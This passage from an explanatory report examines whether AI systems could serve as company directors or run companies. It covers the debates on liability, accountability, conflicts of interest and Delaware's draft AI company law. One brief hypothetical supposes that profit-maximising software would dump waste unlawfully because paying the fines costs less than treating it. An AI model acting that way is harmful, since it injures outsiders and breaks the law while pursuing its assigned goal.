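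The court also held that the duty to preserve messages about the sale began before the lawyers sent their preservation notice, partly because mergers often lead to lawsuits. Deleting a record may not hide much if its contents have already been shared. Krafton's chief executive had deleted his ChatGPT queries, which the company said dated from before it could reasonably have expected a lawsuit, but he had already shared their substance with colleagues, according to Levine and Medina (2026) in *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial*.

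The pet-supplies company should therefore take legal advice on its records when it starts negotiating for the clinics, before anyone threatens to sue. If its lawyers see a real prospect of litigation, the company should switch off automatic deletion for everything connected with the purchase, and the directors should do the same on any personal AI accounts they have used.

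## Should the law let boards hand decisions to AI, or require them to use it?

The advice on challenging AI and keeping records assumes that human directors make the decisions. Some scholars think the law should stop requiring this, while others think it must remain a requirement. A third group expects directors to have a duty to consult AI before they decide.

Legislators have done little so far. Bell said in May 2026 that there was no move in Australia to change the Corporations Act because of AI. Delaware has a draft law for companies that AI agents would run, but it would not let an AI system join an ordinary corporation's board.

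### The case for an AI director

Large companies appoint independent directors, non-executives without close financial ties to the company, to judge the managers impartially. Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, argues that decades of reform have failed to make these directors truly independent, and that AI systems could do the job better. She asks whether software can achieve what the law wants from a fiduciary, someone who must act in another's interests, rather than whether it can feel loyalty.

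*Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway 2026), a review of Li's article, sets out the terms on which Li would let AI systems serve as directors. They could vote and would hold a minority of the seats, but the law would require a certain number of human directors and limit the AI systems' terms. Impartial people would have to choose the training data, which would include past board decisions. The AI directors would owe duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders could sue them. The right to sue is worth little unless the law also makes somebody, such as the supplier or an insurer, pay the damages.

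Resnick (2026), in *The Independence Illusion*, defends Li with the example of Block, a payments company whose board approved the purchase of a struggling music streaming business for $300 million. The seller was Jay-Z, a friend of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A court called the purchase "a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' claim, because friendship alone does not destroy a director's independence under Delaware law. Resnick thinks it is normal for boards to defer to managers like this, since managers usually have to approve the people who will supervise them. He argues that disclosure rules cannot fix this deference, whereas engineers can test and correct software.

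The best argument for an AI director is that a company could test it for favoritism in a way nobody can test a human director. The company could show the system the same 500 proposals twice, changing only whether the seller is the chief executive's friend, and count how often its vote changes.

Li concedes that an AI director would lack social connections and struggle with hard ethical questions, and might dominate the human directors. Heminway is not persuaded enough to raise the idea with the boards she advises, but she asks how different Li's AI director is from the chatbots that directors already consult. The main difference is that an AI director could cast the deciding vote when the humans are evenly split, whereas a chatbot's advice has no effect until a person adopts it. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Pippa Begg of Board Intelligence says that giving AI a formal vote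 would be "a dangerous leap".

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board. Birchall reports that SKAI voted on every item at its first board meeting, and that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful. SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

### Companies without human managers

Petrin (2019), in *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to go well beyond holding a minority of board seats. Petrin separates administrative work, such as scheduling, from judgment work, which requires creativity, strategy and skill with people. Sceptics think judgment work will always need humans, but Petrin finds it easier to imagine machines that outperform humans at everything than to believe that humans will stay ahead in some areas for ever.

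On this view, AI will gradually replace individual directors until a single program does the work of the whole board, which Petrin calls a "fused board". The division between board and managers would then disappear. A board exists largely to monitor managers who might put their own interests first, and properly programmed software would need much less monitoring. Petrin presents this as a thought experiment and takes no position on whether it would be good.

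The law on directors' liability would rarely apply in such a company. Petrin thinks product liability would probably take its place, so that companies and shareholders could sue the developers. It is hard to tell, though, when a business decision is defective. An engineer can usually find the fault when a car's brakes fail, but software that buys a rival because the purchase has a 70% chance of success may have worked perfectly even if the purchase fails. A court would have to examine how the software reached its decision, much as courts now examine how directors reached theirs.

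Armour and Eidenmueller (2019), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, ask what the law would have to regulate if software ran companies. Company law today deals mostly with problems between investors and managers. With software in charge, the main danger would be "algorithmic failure", an unlawful act by the software that seriously harms outsiders. For example, a system set only to maximise profit might calculate that dumping waste and paying the fines costs less than treating it.

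The choice of the company's goals would therefore become much more important. *Self-Driving Corporations?* suggests that regulators could assess the controlling software before a company uses it. The company would also face strict liability, meaning it would pay for harm without proof of fault, and would have to insure against it. Insurers would then have a reason to test the software and charge more for risky systems. This scheme protects outsiders, but it would not help shareholders whose AI-run company lawfully wasted $400 million on a bad takeover.

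### Can a court hold software to account?

The most common objection to AI decision-makers is that nobody can punish them. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee argues that no person or thing should run a business unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it accountable.

Accountability compensates victims and also influences how other managers behave. When the court fined and banned Star's former executives, it gave managers elsewhere a reason to report bad news to their boards. Penalties can't influence software this way, because it has no savings, career or reputation to lose. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that nobody can vouch that a bot is "fit and proper" to be a director.

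Like AI systems, companies can't go to prison or feel ashamed, yet the law treats them as persons. In an earlier article, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2024), Rhee argues that the law could do the same for AI once it acquires self-awareness and agency, and that it could then serve as a director. Courts might not have to wait for self-awareness. According to Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin regard AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would have courts judge them by objective standards, which do not depend on what the system meant to do.

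These answers show that a court could find an AI director at fault and order damages. They are less convincing on deterrence, because a penalty changes future behaviour only if it reaches someone who can change the system. A company can be a legal person partly because courts can also punish the people who run it. If a court banned an AI director, its supplier could offer the same model to another company under a new name, so the ban would have to cover the supplier or the model.

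### Who chooses and instructs the system?

In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) dispute the prediction that technology will make boards redundant. The "tech nirvana fallacy" is the mistake of comparing imperfect human boards with a perfect technology that does not exist. They argue that even well-programmed technology does not remove conflicts of interest, because somebody has to choose and control it. Courts and shareholders should therefore ask whether that person has a conflict. In the short term, too much confidence in the technology might make these conflicts worse.

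Birchall's article reports that when the head of Diligent described its AI board member to a chief executive, the executive replied, "I'd immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI", and said he wanted to make them nervous. He was half joking, but independent directors are there to supervise the chief executive, so he would be choosing his own supervisor, and perhaps its instructions too. An AI instructed to support the company's growth strategy would tend to approve his takeovers, even with no personal ties to him.

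The AI's supplier may also have a conflict of interest. Suppose the garden centres got an AI director from the firm that sells them their pricing software. When the software contract came up for renewal, the AI director would be voting on whether to keep paying its own maker.

Resnick replies that AI directors only have to be better than the human ones, whom managers also help to choose. That is fair, and comparing a real AI product with ideal directors who read every page and fear nobody would be as wrong as comparing real directors with an ideal AI. The comparison should be between the directors a company actually has and a particular system, chosen and instructed by particular people.

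Companies could reduce the conflict by letting shareholders or independent directors choose the system and write its instructions, and by paying outsiders to test it. But then a small group of people would make one of the most important decisions in the company, and somebody would have to supervise them.

### Are five directors better than one system?

The third argument for human boards is that a diverse group makes better decisions than any one of its members. Bell quotes the judges in *Daniels*, who valued the "varied wisdom" of people from different commercial backgrounds. The judges also thought business decisions may rest on political insight, a feel for economic trends and trust in other people. Petrin expects AI to reproduce the benefits of group decision-making.

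A group can judge better than any one of its members when their mistakes are unrelated. For example, if five directors each have an independent 70% chance of judging a proposal correctly, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Five copies of an AI system with the same accuracy would still be right only 70% of the time if they all made the same mistakes.

Now suppose an AI system takes one of the five seats, roughly as Li proposes, and is right with probability *a*. The majority is right if the system is right and at least two of the four humans agree with it, or if the system is wrong and at least three humans are right. The chance of a correct decision is therefore:

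0.916*a* + 0.652(1 − *a*)

| How often the AI system is right | AI system alone | Four humans and the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% |

A board of humans and an AI system does better than the system alone until the system is right about 89% of the time. Above that, the humans too often outvote the system when it is right. The argument from debate therefore weakens as AI improves, at least if debate is meant to get the right answer.

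The calculation overstates the accuracy of human boards, because directors who read the same board pack and know the same people tend to make the same mistakes. It also assumes that the directors decide before they see the system's answer. If they all copy that answer, the board is only as accurate as the system. A board makes too few takeovers to fill in the table for takeover decisions.

### Arguments that better AI would not answer

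Many board decisions have no measurable right answer. Suppose closing a garden centre would save $1 million a year, but 30 people in a small town would lose their jobs. A better forecast would help the directors predict the effects of each choice more precisely, but it wouldn't settle how much the jobs should count against the profit. Petrin thinks AI managers could pursue the interests of several groups at once. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, and the software might give too little to whatever the company finds hard to measure.

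The argument about conflicts of interest may even become stronger as AI systems improve. The other directors would probably notice if a weak system had been instructed to favour the chief executive, but a highly capable one would produce better arguments for his projects.

Accountability depends more on the law than on how capable the AI is. Courts would have nothing to punish if a system never made mistakes, but one that was right 99% of the time would still occasionally cause a disaster, and legislators would have to decide who was legally responsible.

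### Could directors be required to use AI?

It can be careless not to use an available tool. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held a tug company responsible for losing coal barges in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

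Several scholars apply similar reasoning to boards. Bell reports that Godwin broadly agrees that directors have a duty to use AI, and thinks using it may help them show a rational belief in their decision. Möslein suggests that the duty to be informed "may well evolve" into a duty to obtain AI predictions. Patrick O'Malley argues that the protection of the business judgment rule will increasingly depend on whether a board used every AI tool that could have added value. Locke and Bird point out that directors could be at fault whether or not they use AI. If they refuse to use it because they cannot judge its output independently, they may be failing to act in the company's best interests.

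Zhao, in *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions*, makes the most definite proposal. Boards would have a duty to let AI suggest options and to disclose how they responded. Zhao thinks AI would be particularly helpful when a board has to decide urgently using a lot of data.

AI could also make directors less dependent on managers. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* argues that directors who can search company and public information for themselves are much less likely to be "in the dark", but will also have more to review before each meeting. *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law*, by Michael Siebecker, would go beyond a duty to consult AI. It argues that because technology can now predict so many more risks, the law may no longer be able to justify holding directors liable only for gross negligence or an utter failure of oversight.

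Bell replies that a rule requiring boards to consult the "universe" of digital information may be too prescriptive, because boards often have to decide under time pressure. He says directors should ask whether they have "sufficient and reliable information to make an informed decision", not whether they have seen everything that might be relevant. But for decisions involving large volumes of data, he thinks directors may increasingly benefit from asking whether they have consulted suitable programs.

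Bell's test seems better than a general duty to use AI, because it can require AI for one task and not for another. Suppose the rival garden centre chain has 3,000 supplier contracts, and some of them let the supplier leave if the chain changes hands. Losing those suppliers could ruin the deal. AI can search all the contracts within hours, and the company's lawyers can check every clause it finds. A board that checked only 50 contracts might soon look as careless as the tug company. An AI forecast of whether the two businesses will work well together is much less reliable, and a board could reasonably do without it.

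Zhao's disclosure rule might also put pressure on directors to follow the AI system's suggestions. If a director rejected a suggestion and her decision lost money, her own disclosure would be the best evidence against her. If she had followed it, she could at least say that she had done what the system recommended. Nervous directors might therefore follow bad suggestions that careful directors would reject.

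### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware's proposal began with a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026. Senator Stephanie Hansen, a supporter, told Delaware News that it would let the state "test the use of agentic AI in corporate governance". The resulting draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would need a three-fifths vote in each house. The effort was still under way in late October, according to Heminway.

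The draft would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which would have a single owner, no board, and an AI agent as its manager. The first AICs would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a trial of up to 24 months in which the state can exempt companies from some rules. An AIC could not be a bank and could deal only with other organisations. Its owner would have to be able to shut the agent down.

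In the Fortune article *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal form would make AI agents more accountable by creating "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. Supporters told Spotlight Delaware that the trial would show how autonomous AI businesses operate. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, because Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would run the programme and Nay founded the firm building it.

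The draft answers some of the legal questions about AI agents. In *Quoine*, the judges had to work out what a programmer had believed. Under the draft, a court would instead presume that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts.

It is less clear about who pays. The owner must put in enough cash to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means, among other things, that its assets exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. If the AIC meets this test, ownership alone does not make the owner liable for the agent's acts. This protection does not apply if the owner used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose.

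Suppose the minimum capital is $1 million and an AIC has $2 million in assets and no debts. Its agent breaks a contract, and a court orders the AIC to pay a supplier $10 million. If the owner's liability is limited, the supplier gets $2 million and loses the other $8 million. But the draft also requires the owner to add whatever capital is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this. Read literally, this rule would make the owner add at least $9 million, and the supplier would be paid in full. The two rules conflict, and legislators would need to decide which one they meant.

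An AIC's owner can be an ordinary Delaware corporation. A retailer's board could therefore set up an AIC to do all the retailer's buying, write the AIC's statement of purpose, choose the agent and leave the rest to it. The retailer would owe the AIC duties of care and loyalty, and the retailer's directors would still owe their usual duties to the retailer. The draft would let the board hand over a whole line of business, though it would not give an AI system a vote on the retailer's board.

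### Is it enough that somebody pays?

Supporters and opponents of AI decision-makers disagree most about whether responsibility requires a human decision or only someone to pay for the harm. Armour and Eidenmueller's insurance scheme would ensure payment without a human decision-maker. Rhee later argued that a manager must be able to bear duties.

Compensation works well for ordinary legal wrongs. If an AI-run company overcharges its customers by $3 million and an insurer refunds them, few will mind that no director set the prices.

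However, boards also make lawful decisions that hurt people. If an AI system closes a profitable factory because the money would earn slightly more elsewhere, 900 workers may have no legal claim, so the insurer would have nothing to pay. The workers can still expect somebody to explain why their jobs mattered less than the extra profit, and to face shareholders, reporters and neighbours afterwards. Human directors often do this badly, but a liability rule doesn't require anyone to do it.

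The two sides also disagree about whether a human who is less accurate than an AI system adds anything by reviewing its decisions. The experiments on human review suggest that she may do more harm than good if her job is to catch mistakes. Her lower accuracy matters much less if her job is to decide whether the company should pursue a particular aim, or to answer for the result, though she still needs the information and authority to refuse.
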